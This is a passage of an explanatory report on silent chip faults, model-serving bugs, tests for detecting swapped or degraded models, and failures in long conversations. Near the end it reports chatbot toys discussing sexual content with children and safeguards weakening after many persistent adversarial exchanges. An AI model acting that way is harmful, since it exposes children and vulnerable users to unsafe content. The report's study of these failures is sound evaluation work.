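4. They then rerun the failed step on the suspect machines and on healthy ones, and compare all the intermediate results. The first difference identifies the bad GPU.

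In a comparison on real cases, the vendor's diagnostic tools found 30% of the confirmed defective GPUs, the popular stress test GPU-Burn found 20%, and a method that searches for inputs that reveal faults found 37.5%. Rerunning the workload found all of them, but partly because ByteDance uses reruns to confirm defects when the vendor's tools find nothing. A faulty GPU is therefore never counted if neither method can reproduce the fault. When the researchers inserted artificial faults into training, their system found 91%.

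Some of the real faults produced errors extremely rarely. Among the GPUs confirmed to be faulty, the share of reruns that produced an error ranged from 100% down to 0.000001%, or 1 in 100 million. The researchers concluded that passing a fixed-length stress test is not a reliable reason to accept a GPU.

Rerunning the workload helps only once somebody suspects a problem. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes checks that run during ByteDance's training jobs. For a matrix multiplication C = A × B, one check tests whether the row totals of C equal A multiplied by the row totals of B, which takes much less computation than repeating the whole multiplication. Another compares the two results of calculations that training already repeats to save memory. The system recalculates suspicious results when the GPU would otherwise be idle.

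In 35 million GPU-hours, this system found 18 incidents involving 13 faulty GPUs, and it slowed training by 0.86%. Three of the incidents had caused a visible training failure. Without the checks, the company would probably have missed most of the others or attributed them to ordinary fluctuations.

It is harder to say whether such errors damage the finished model. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulated GPU faults during training and found that training tolerates infrequent errors, but that faults in some circuits and number formats can ruin it even at moderate rates. Meta warned in 2025 that corrupted values can make training appear to progress without any real improvement, and that engineers may need weeks or months to notice. It also pointed out that one bad chip in a system serving a finished model can give wrong results to thousands of users. A user who gets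 an odd answer from a chatbot cannot tell that a chip caused it.

### Chips that deteriorate in service

Some bad chips begin to fail only after they enter service. Dixit and colleagues ran the same computation on one device once a day and got the first wrong answer after six months. They took this as evidence that the device had degraded. This result alone is weak evidence, because a fault that was present from the start and caused an error in about one of every 180 runs could also have produced it.

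More persuasive evidence comes from chips that Google returned to vendors. Mitra and colleagues report that 29% were early-life failures, which now failed tests they had once passed. In another 18%, the vendor found and fixed a gap in its tests. In 10%, the vendor knew of a gap but had not managed to write a test that worked. A further 7% were damaged on the way to the vendor. Even with burn-in at the factory, early-life failures made up about half of the cases in which the vendor identified why the chip had escaped its tests.

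Vendors reported "no trouble found" for the largest group, 36%, meaning that they could not reproduce the problem. A chip with this result could still be faulty, because vendors often cannot run the full workload that exposed the fault. Some of these chips may have had design bugs. Others may have been sound, because Google sometimes sent back several chips from a failed system without knowing which one had caused the failure.

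A restart can also hide a fault. Lei and colleagues describe a GPU with a memory fault that passed every offline test after a reboot, then failed again a month later. A chip loses power on its way to a vendor, so some faults may well disappear for a while.

At ByteDance, 25% of the chip faults appeared during burn-in before deployment, 25% in the first two months of service, 10% within six months and 40% at around one year. Researchers disagree about why chips deteriorate. Zheng and colleagues blame ageing, citing a vendor's analysis that sustained heavy computation gradually changes the resistance of circuits. Mitra and colleagues do not expect ordinary ageing to be the cause in Google's fleet, because the chips usually fail long before the end of their expected lifetimes.

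This disagreement may be partly about words, since a weak chip that wears out in a year fits either description. ByteDance's GPUs also do unusually heavy work. The ByteDance percentages come from only 23 GPUs, and engineers can first notice errors long after they began. However, a GPU's error rate typically rose after it started to fail, which supports the view that the hardware was getting worse.

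### Testing chips while they are in use

For one widely used server platform at Google, Mitra and colleagues report where the company caught its defective machines:

| How Google caught the machine | Share of defective machines | Per million machines |
|---|---|---|
| Tests after installation, before use | 12% | 479 |
| Online and offline tests during service | 29% | 1,099 |
| System-health forensics | 49% | 1,886 |
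| Checks in users' software | 10% | 393 |

Each row counts only the faulty machines that the methods above it had missed, so the table does not show how well each method would do alone. A few days of testing before use found only about one in eight of the faulty machines in the table.

System-health forensics means looking for suspicious patterns in crashes and error reports. One of Google's rules flags a processor core if, within 30 days, it accounts for at least 80% of a machine's operating-system crashes, with five or more crashes in at least three different functions. A software bug would tend to crash the same function on any core, whereas a hardware defect usually affects one core and can disrupt many functions. Further tests showed that over 70% of the flagged cores could silently corrupt data, fewer than 10% were false alarms, and the rest were unclear.

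Meta tests its whole fleet periodically. Its Fleetscanner tool runs when a machine is already out of service for maintenance, such as a software upgrade or a repair. A second tool, Ripple, runs very short tests alongside live work. Dixit and colleagues compared the two on one family of processor defects:

| | Fleetscanner | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a test | about 1 minute | about 0.04 seconds |
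| Share of all detected defects that it found | 93% | 77% |
| Share that only this tool found | 23% | 7% |
| Time to find the 70% that both can detect | about 6 months | about 15 days |

Fleetscanner's longer tests found more faults, but Ripple found some that they missed. Those faults appeared only when the chip switched frequently between test instructions and ordinary work, which fits the ITHICA finding that context matters. When engineers discover a new kind of fault, they can also use Ripple to check the whole fleet for it within a couple of weeks.

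Meta says that by 2025 Fleetscanner covered its fleet every 45 to 60 days. Even with perfect tests, a chip that became faulty at a random moment in a 60-day cycle would stay in service for another 30 days on average. Meta has since added Hardware Sentinel, which detects unusual patterns of software errors on individual cores, and says it outperforms the test-based methods by 41%. It seems to work less well on GPUs. When Zheng and colleagues applied it to ByteDance's cases, it found only 17.5% of the defective GPUs, because the logs usually contained nothing abnormal until it was too late.

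### The chips that nobody catches

All these studies share a selection problem, because researchers can study only faulty chips that someone has already detected. Vavelidou and colleagues acknowledge that other tests and complaints had identified the servers they studied. Google's screening tests stress arithmetic heavily, which may be why ITHICA's arithmetic checks caught the most machines. Faults in other parts of a chip could be more common than the results suggest.

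The choice of which chips to test can also make a test look better or worse than it is. Lei and colleagues found that a vendor's diagnostics caught only two of eight faulty machines, although an earlier study had reported about 70%. They attribute this to ByteDance having already screened its GPUs with offline stress tests before training, which removed the easily detected faulty ones. Google also selects which defective chips to send back. It returns fewer than 10% of them, choosing those that look most worth investigating, so the 29% for early-life failures may not hold for the rest.

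The overlap between Meta's two tools allows a rough estimate of how many defects both missed. If the tools found defects independently, and every defect was equally easy to find, the total would be 93 × 77 / 70, or about 102 for every 100 detected, so only about 2% would have escaped both. But Meta adapted Ripple's tests from its out-of-production tests, so a fault that one tool misses is more likely to escape the other as well. The true number is probably higher, but there is no way to tell from the data by how much. Mitra and colleagues repeatedly saw detections dwindle until a set of tests seemed complete, then found many more bad chips with additional tests.

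A less biased study would test randomly chosen chips, including ones that nobody suspects, for a long time. At Google's estimated rate, a sample of 3,000 chips would contain about three that silently corrupt data. To have a 95% chance of catching each one, assuming it fails at the median error rate, the study would need about 11 million chip-hours of testing.

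## Faults in how some copies of a model are served

A chatbot can also give bad answers even when its chips work properly and its weights are correct, because the software that serves the model can behave differently on different servers, or on the same server at different times of day.

### Why identical weights give different answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token takes billions of additions and multiplications, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. ByteDance's engineers kept that order the same so that they could compare chips, but a company serving millions of people usually doesn't. Its servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up long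 sums. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab considers this changing batch size the main reason nearly all services give varying answers. The effect occurs on GPUs, ordinary processors and Google's TPU chips.

Rounding usually doesn't change the text. Du (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same model on the same hardware in two 16-bit number formats, always taking the most probable token, and got different outputs. Whether a given token changed depended mainly on how close the top two candidates were. When they nearly tie, rounding can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports similar differences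 across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Using 32-bit numbers removed nearly all of the variation, but they take twice the memory of 16-bit numbers.

This kind of noise is hardly a defect, since the other answer is usually about as good, but it makes real defects harder to find. Engineers have to check that two servers return the same range of texts with the same probabilities, which takes many more samples than checking that they return the same text.

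Compressing a model's weights can seriously harm its performance. Many companies store each weight in 8 or even 4 bits to save memory, which is called quantization. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) gave 20 coding problems to several versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The success rate was 67% with 32-bit weights and zero with one common 4-bit format. The 8-bit version (53%) did better than the 16-bit version (39%), so something other than the number of bits probably mattered too.

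Serving can also go wrong when the system chooses a server for each request or picks a token from the model's probabilities. Anthropic had faults in both steps in August and September 2025.

### Anthropic's three bugs

On 5 August, Anthropic's routing system began mistakenly sending some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming feature that would accept up to a million tokens of input. Short requests got worse answers there, though Anthropic did not explain why or say how much worse. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more short requests to these servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

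About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The routing was also "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Some users could therefore get poor answers repeatedly while others with the same subscription noticed nothing. Misrouting was rare for customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and said it would reach every platform by 18 September.

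On 25 August, engineers installed a faulty configuration on the TPU servers behind Anthropic's own service. A speed optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked questions in English got answers with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

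The hardest bug to diagnose was in the code that picks each token. Claude chooses partly at random, but only among the likelier tokens: the code ranks them and keeps the top ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. The probabilities are spread over many chips, so the chips have to coordinate to produce the ranking. The trouble developed in four steps:

1. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its TPU code occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, was zero. The model should always choose that token at zero temperature. Engineers added a workaround.
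2. They later traced the problem to rounding. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler could convert some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. Between 0.25 and 0.5, neighbouring numbers in the 16-bit format are about 0.002 apart, so 0.4001 and 0.4004 become the same number, while in 32 bits they stay different. Two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token could therefore disagree, and the token sometimes dropped out altogether.
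3. In late August 2025, engineers deployed new code that fixed this mismatch. Since they believed they had dealt with the root cause, they also removed the workaround.
4. The workaround had been hiding another bug. To save time, the code used an approximate top-k operation, a shortcut for finding the k most probable tokens. It should make mistakes only among the least likely of them. A bug in the compiler sometimes made it return completely wrong results, so that the most probable token could disappear again.

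The compiler bug caused no visible failures until a repair exposed it. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Like some of the faulty chips, it also depended on which operations ran before and after, and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user complaints that fitted the bug. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. It then switched to the exact version of the operation because it had found that this was no longer prohibitively slow.

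### Why Anthropic took weeks to find them

Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones, and it opened an investigation only in late August, when they continued and became more frequent. On 9 September, Anthropic described two of the bugs on its status page, in *Model output quality* (2025), and thanked users whose detailed reports had helped isolate them.

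The company's benchmarks missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A stray character in a solution annoys a reader but may leave the final answer correct, and many benchmarks score only the final answer. Anthropic also said it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests is about as diluted as the one in the earlier example, which took 825,000 tasks per version to detect, so even a much better benchmark might have missed the routing error in its first weeks.

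Engineers also had trouble seeing the bad answers because Anthropic's privacy rules limit their access to conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback. The three bugs overlapped and caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints seemed contradictory and pointed to no single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

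Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish a working implementation from a broken one, and said it would continuously run quality evaluations on the servers that customers use. Running them there matters because a test on a separate machine cannot reveal routing errors. Anthropic also promised tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy, and added a check for unexpected characters before each deployment.

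InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter who objected that the company was relying more on evaluations when it seemed to lack ordinary unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. The criticism is fair for the top-k bug. Although most messages have no single correct reply, there is only one correct list of the most probable tokens, and Anthropic's demonstration code produced it on an ordinary processor. An automatic test could easily have compared that list with the faulty one, but it would have needed to include one of the batch sizes that triggered the bug. Counting the short requests that reached long-context servers would probably have exposed the routing error without anyone having to judge an answer.

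### The same weights from different companies

Anthropic controlled all the software involved, but when a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with enough hardware can offer the model to customers, using its own chips, serving software and compression. The Chinese company Moonshot AI, which released the open-weight model Kimi K2, found that the model's performance varied between providers and that customers had no easy way to check. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) describes the test program the company published in response, which sends a fixed set of requests to a provider and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the program checks whether the model calls a tool, such as a search function, and what the call contains.

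vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how much can go wrong without any change to the weights. An engineer ran the verifier's roughly 4,000 requests on Kimi K2 using vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models:

| Service | Tool calls attempted | Valid tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's official service | 1,286 | 1,286 |
| vLLM, first attempt | 248 | 218 |
| vLLM, after repairs | 1,325 | 1,007 |

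The engineer found three causes. First, vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to start its reply, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text. vLLM had dropped the setting for this marker because, for security, it passes on only settings that a model's files explicitly declare. Second, vLLM converted empty messages into a form that Kimi's formatting code did not expect, which put stray code into the prompt. Third, vLLM rejected otherwise good tool calls if their labels differed slightly from the official format.

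Most of the remaining 318 invalid calls occurred because the model itself sometimes called tools that the current request did not offer. Moonshot's service uses a component to prevent this and also cleans up old tool-call labels before they reach the model. Part of the quality that customers associate with Kimi K2 therefore comes from software outside the published weights, so another company could copy the weights perfectly and still offer a worse product.

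Moonshot later released a broader verifier alongside Kimi K2.6. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says many early complaints came from customers or providers using the wrong sampling settings, but that subtler differences between providers were also "widespread". The newer verifier has six parts, including image tests, coding tasks and a mathematics exam with very long answers. Moonshot uses the exam to catch memory-handling bugs and compression damage that short benchmarks miss. The full procedure takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot sells access to its own models, so it benefits when rival providers look unreliable, but other researchers have found similar variation with statistical tests.

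### Testing whether two services run the same model

Gao and colleagues designed a test that needs nothing from the provider except text. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, and asks whether the two sets of answers could have come from one source. It works as follows:

1. Choose 25 prompts, such as the beginnings of Wikipedia paragraphs, and collect about ten answers to each from both sources, which makes 250 answers per source.
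2. Measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token.
3. Find the average similarity between two trusted answers, between two answers from the service, and between one of each. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the last.
4. Mix all the answers together, split them at random into two groups, and repeat the calculation. After many random splits, see how often the result is as large as the real one. If this happens less than 5% of the time, conclude that the sources differ.

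Suppose two trusted answers match on average at 12 of 50 positions, two answers from the service match at 14, and a trusted answer and a service answer match at 11. The result is 12 + 14 − (2 × 11) = 4. If both sources ran the same model in the same way, all three averages would be about equal and the result would be close to zero. The random splits show how far the result could be from zero by chance alone.

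With 250 answers from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of compressed and watermarked versions (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written). In other words, it typically caught a changed model about three times in four. The power varied enormously between models:

| Change | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
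| 4-bit compression | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| 8-bit compression | 79% | 8% | 100% |
| Watermark | 100% | 62% | 97% |
| No change (false alarms) | 5% | 5% | 7% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the test was barely more likely to flag 8-bit compression than to raise a false alarm. Commercial services often return plain text instead of tokens, so the tester has to compare individual characters. This lowered the detection rate for 8-bit compression of Llama 3 8B to 30%, but using 50 answers per prompt raised it to 96%. The test detected replacement with a model from another family 100% of the time.

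In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 Llama services from nine companies and flagged 11 of them. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's published weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a completely different model, did. A service that differs from the original does not always perform worse. Amazon's version of Llama 3 8B failed the audit but solved 19% of the coding problems, compared with 17% for the original.

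A pass is also weak evidence that a copy is faithful. The researchers used a stricter threshold in the audit to avoid false accusations, and under those conditions the test almost never detected 8-bit compression of Llama 3 8B. Together AI passed on every model, though it disclosed that it used compression. The paper declares that one of the researchers, Percy Liang, is a co-founder of Together AI.

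*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found the same test less effective, with less than 20% power against compression of a smaller model. The test also sometimes measured a large distance between two copies of the same model, even with a reputable provider, apparently because they ran on different serving software. This difference is a false alarm for somebody trying to prove that a company has secretly swapped models, but it may be a real defect for a customer. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) similarly argues that ordinary operations can change what a service delivers even though the provider considers it the same model throughout.

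### Cheaper tests, and faults that come and go

Newer tests get more information from each request. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model picks from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Each model consistently picks some options more often than others, so the pattern of choices works as a fingerprint. The researchers tried all 240 possible substitutions among 16 recent models, using five questions asked 50 times each, again 250 requests. They examined four models more closely and reached the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time for each. Each audit cost no more than five cents. However, a service can also fail the test because its system prompt or sampling settings have changed, and the test cannot distinguish this from a swapped model.

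Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes to a model using prompts on which two tokens are almost equally likely. To find these prompts, they send random short prompts to a service three times each at zero temperature and keep the ones that produce more than one answer. Even a tiny change to the model tends to make one of the two tokens win every time. A later check needs just 15 requests, three for each of five prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.9 at detecting small changes, and hourly checks cost about $2 a year. The best version of Gao and colleagues' test scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

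The researchers then watched 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change occurred because Together AI had redirected a model to an entirely different one, according to the company's public change log. The method compares a service only with its own past, so it would miss a fault that was there from the start.

All these tests work best when a service is consistently different, but Anthropic's faults were intermittent. In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both consistent and intermittent differences in seven services offering a DeepSeek model. They sent 12 short prompts to each service 50 times. DeepSeek's own service matched the reference, and the other six did not. They also generated 20 long passages on each service and measured how far each one strayed from the reference model's predictions. The rankings did not agree.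 StreamLake's typical passage was closer to the reference than any other service's, but its worst passages were among the furthest away.

DigitalOcean had the most extreme passages. On a benchmark of computer tasks, its success rate fell from 83% on the quarter of tasks that used the model least to 14% on the quarter that used it most. Occasional bad stretches are a plausible but far from proven explanation. A long task has more chances to run into one, but long tasks are usually harder anyway, the gap between DigitalOcean and the comparison service did not grow steadily with use, and the researchers ran the benchmark and the passages at different times.

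An outside audit would probably have missed Anthropic's routing error at first. At a rate of 0.8%, about two of 250 independent requests would have gone to the wrong servers, too few to shift any of these statistics noticeably. In the worst hour, about 40 would have. The company can use much more powerful checks because it controls the random numbers used to choose each token. *DiFR* (2025) points out that generation becomes nearly deterministic when two servers use the same random seed. Engineers can then compare the outputs token by token instead of collecting hundreds of answers to compare two distributions.

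## Faults that appear only after long or interrupted use

Most of these comparisons use a fresh session for each prompt. Real users continue the same conversation for hours, leave it idle for an hour, and let the product store notes about them. A state-dependent fault is one that appears only after this kind of history.

A fault that appears only after an hour's pause may be common in everyday use, since many people take breaks that long. Testers can find a rare fault by sending more fresh prompts, but no number of fresh prompts will reveal this one. Chips that weaken in use pass factory tests for a similar reason.

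Long use also produces more failures simply because it involves more replies. If every reply has a 1% chance of being bad, regardless of what came before, a 50-reply conversation has about a 40% chance of containing at least one bad reply. A fault is state-dependent only if the history changes the failure rate. The fault in this example is not, so testers can measure it with fresh prompts.

### The Claude Code bug of March 2026

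The clearest documented case comes from Anthropic's April 2026 account of complaints about Claude Code. Claude's reasoning during a programming task normally stays in the conversation history, so on later turns it can see why it made each edit. Anthropic caches recent prompts to make the next request cheaper and faster, but drops them after a period of inactivity. A user who returns after a long break therefore pays to have the history processed again. On 26 March, engineers released a change to reduce this cost. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code would clear the old reasoning once, then go back to sending the full history.

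Once a session had passed the idle threshold, a fault cleared Claude's earlier reasoning on every later turn, because each request made the server keep only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, that started a new turn, and Claude lost even the reasoning behind its current step. Users saw Claude forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The shortened requests also missed the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some people used up their allowances unusually fast.

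Neither the model nor the API (the service that lets other companies' programs use Claude) had changed, so a benchmark run through the API would have shown nothing wrong.

Anthropic lists the checks that the change passed without explaining why each one missed the bug, but the mechanism suggests some reasons. The faulty code worked correctly on the first turn after a break. To catch the bug, a test had to simulate an idle hour, send at least two more messages, and check which reasoning was still in the request. A unit test that cleared the reasoning once would have passed, and so would an end-to-end test that opened a new session, completed a task and stopped.

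The changed code alone may have looked harmless to reviewers, because the bug arose from how Claude Code's handling of history interacted with the API and the reasoning feature. When Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the same change along with the other code needed for context, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

Staff used Claude Code every day, but two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company and changed how messages queued on the server. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested customers' builds. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April. Anthropic has promised that more of its staff will use the exact public build. This should help with the first kind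 of interference but not the second, which affected public builds too.

### The other two changes

Two other changes made Claude Code worse that spring, and neither needed a history:

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Old reasoning cleared on every turn after an idle hour | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
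| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic told users about the lower reasoning default and later made the effort setting more visible, but most of them stayed on medium.

The length instruction in the system prompt limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. It passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. The original evaluations were either too small to detect the drop or lacked the tasks on which performance fell.

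The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, before two of the changes had been made, and at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had a similar episode in 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the Codex team found no single large cause for a steady decline. The team blamed several smaller problems and some shifts in behaviour, which new features such as compaction had partly encouraged. Compaction summarises a long session so that it can continue. People who use Codex only for short jobs would therefore rarely encounter compaction's side effects.

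### Toys and chatbots in long conversations

In February 2023, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge* that its Bing chatbot could become repetitive or depart from its intended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. The company had not fully envisioned people using the chatbot for social entertainment. It then limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, according to TechFinitive's *Microsoft responds to Bing AI chat search engine ‘confusion’*. The limits prevented long sessions but did not repair the model.

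Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four children's toys with built-in chatbots for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report for the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund. One toy, Robot MINI, could not stay connected to the internet. They asked the other three about sex, drugs and violence early in a conversation, and tried mature topics again in conversations lasting from ten minutes to an hour.

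| Toy | Early in a conversation | In longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy | Gave some information, then tried to change the subject | Discussed sexually explicit topics in detail and introduced new ones |
| Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio (unrelated to xAI's model) | Often claimed not to know and changed the subject | Kept clear limits |
| Miko 3, a small robot from Miko | Usually referred the child to an adult | Kept almost no history, so long conversations were not possible |

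Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. Miko 3 may have been safer partly because it retained so little of what it was told. When a researcher told it a favourite colour and immediately asked what the colour was, it could not answer.

Murray and colleagues tested only one toy of each kind and gave examples rather than failure rates. They noted that a toy could answer the same question differently each time. They also asked more persistently in at least one of the long conversations, so the results do not separate the effects of length and pressure. They thought a child was unlikely to ask such questions in the same way. Pressure does not fully explain Kumma's behaviour, though, because the toy also brought up explicit subjects the researchers had not mentioned.

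*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) also found, using a child-safety benchmark, that repeated follow-up questions about subjects such as self-harm, sex and family gradually weakened the answers of several small open models. Answers to harmless questions were generally more stable.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy the day after PIRG published its findings, and FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its AI teddy bear, Kumma, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. By December 2025 Kumma was on sale again, and PIRG reported that it no longer taught children to light matches or told them about kinks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Steps In After FoloToy's AI Teddy Bear Talks Inappropriate Sexual Topics* adds that FoloToy suspended sales of all its products and began a safety audit.

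In Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI responded that GPT-5 was significantly more reliable over long conversations and that GPT-4o was no longer ChatGPT's default model. But toymakers choose their own default model, so replacing the one in ChatGPT does not by itself make a toy safer.

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal intent, but after many more messages give an answer that broke its safety rules.

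OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) described a new test set of difficult long conversations based on real situations. The company estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations. By then, it had also added reminders to take breaks.

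OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry warning signs from one chat to another. In OpenAI's own deliberately difficult tests of long single conversations, updates to ChatGPT improved safe responses by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. These results are good evidence of improvement but do not show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary long conversations.

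OpenAI's summaries are a stored history, so an inaccurate one could affect a later chat in a way that no test in a fresh session would reveal. In the company's evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

Tests can also miss faults in agents that work alone for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that existing evaluations missed failures that appeared in limited internal use of one such model, and that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs.

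### Controlled experiments on conversations

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, kept the task the same and varied only how the user presented it. They took 600 instructions from existing tests of programming, arithmetic, summarising and other skills, and split each into pieces. A problem about making snowballs, for example, became a vague opening question followed by separate messages about the target, the hourly output and the rate of melting. Each model then met the tasks in three forms:

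1. The original instruction in a single message.
2. All the pieces in a single message, as a list.
3. The pieces spread over several turns, from a simulated user who revealed at most one at a time.

Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, scores averaged 95% of those on the original tasks when the pieces of each task were given together as a list, so rewording the tasks did little harm. Spreading the pieces over several turns cut scores by 39% on average. Every task was run ten times to separate ability from consistency. A model's near-best score (its 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between its near-best and near-worst scores more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but much less reliably.

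In a smaller experiment with two models, the problem appeared as soon as the instruction was spread over two turns. A tester can therefore find this fault in a short conversation if the user leaves something out at first. Laban and colleagues observed that models guessed the missing details, offered a full answer too early and then relied on it. Repeating at each turn everything the user had said so far raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59% to 65%, far below the 93% it scored on the original instructions.

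Researchers disagree about the cause. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) argues that models rely too heavily on their own earlier replies, which carries errors forward. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that models can still do the tasks but misread what the user wants. If the second explanation is right, better interpretation of the user's messages could fix much of the problem without a more capable model. On either account, a high score on complete instructions is weak evidence of how a model will handle a user who explains things gradually.

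Most of the models in that experiment are now old, and newer ones do better on some tests. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026), presenting the possible answers to a question in sequence instead of all at once lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 16.8 points and GPT-5.2's by only 2.3. Larger models still struggled to stick to a decision not to answer when the user kept pressing. *MIRAGE* (2026), a test of how assistants use evidence from a user's past, found that GPT-5's performance stayed nearly stable as the state of the conversation changed, while that of Claude Haiku 4.5 and several open models declined more. In *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026), the effect of conversation length depended on the model, and Microsoft's Phi-4 became more accurate as conversations went on.

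Other results are less encouraging. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which used real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75 on the first question to 59 on the next, though the follow-up questions may simply have been harder. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that question answering was worse in multi-turn conversations than in single-turn ones, even when the model could search for documents. Single-turn scores did not predict the size of the drop. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six mostly older models wrote code while the requirements changed over eight turns. Depending on the model, the code lost some previously correct behaviour in 40% to 73% of tasks.

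Safeguards can weaken further over much longer conversations. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, had a second copy of each model play a persistent user. Three open models gave safe first replies 85% to 100% of the time, but only 15% to 44% of their replies were safe after about 50 exchanges. In some stretches the replies became less safe even as the user's messages became less openly harmful, which suggests that the earlier conversation contributed to the decline. The experiment used only two harmful requests and one automatic judge, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

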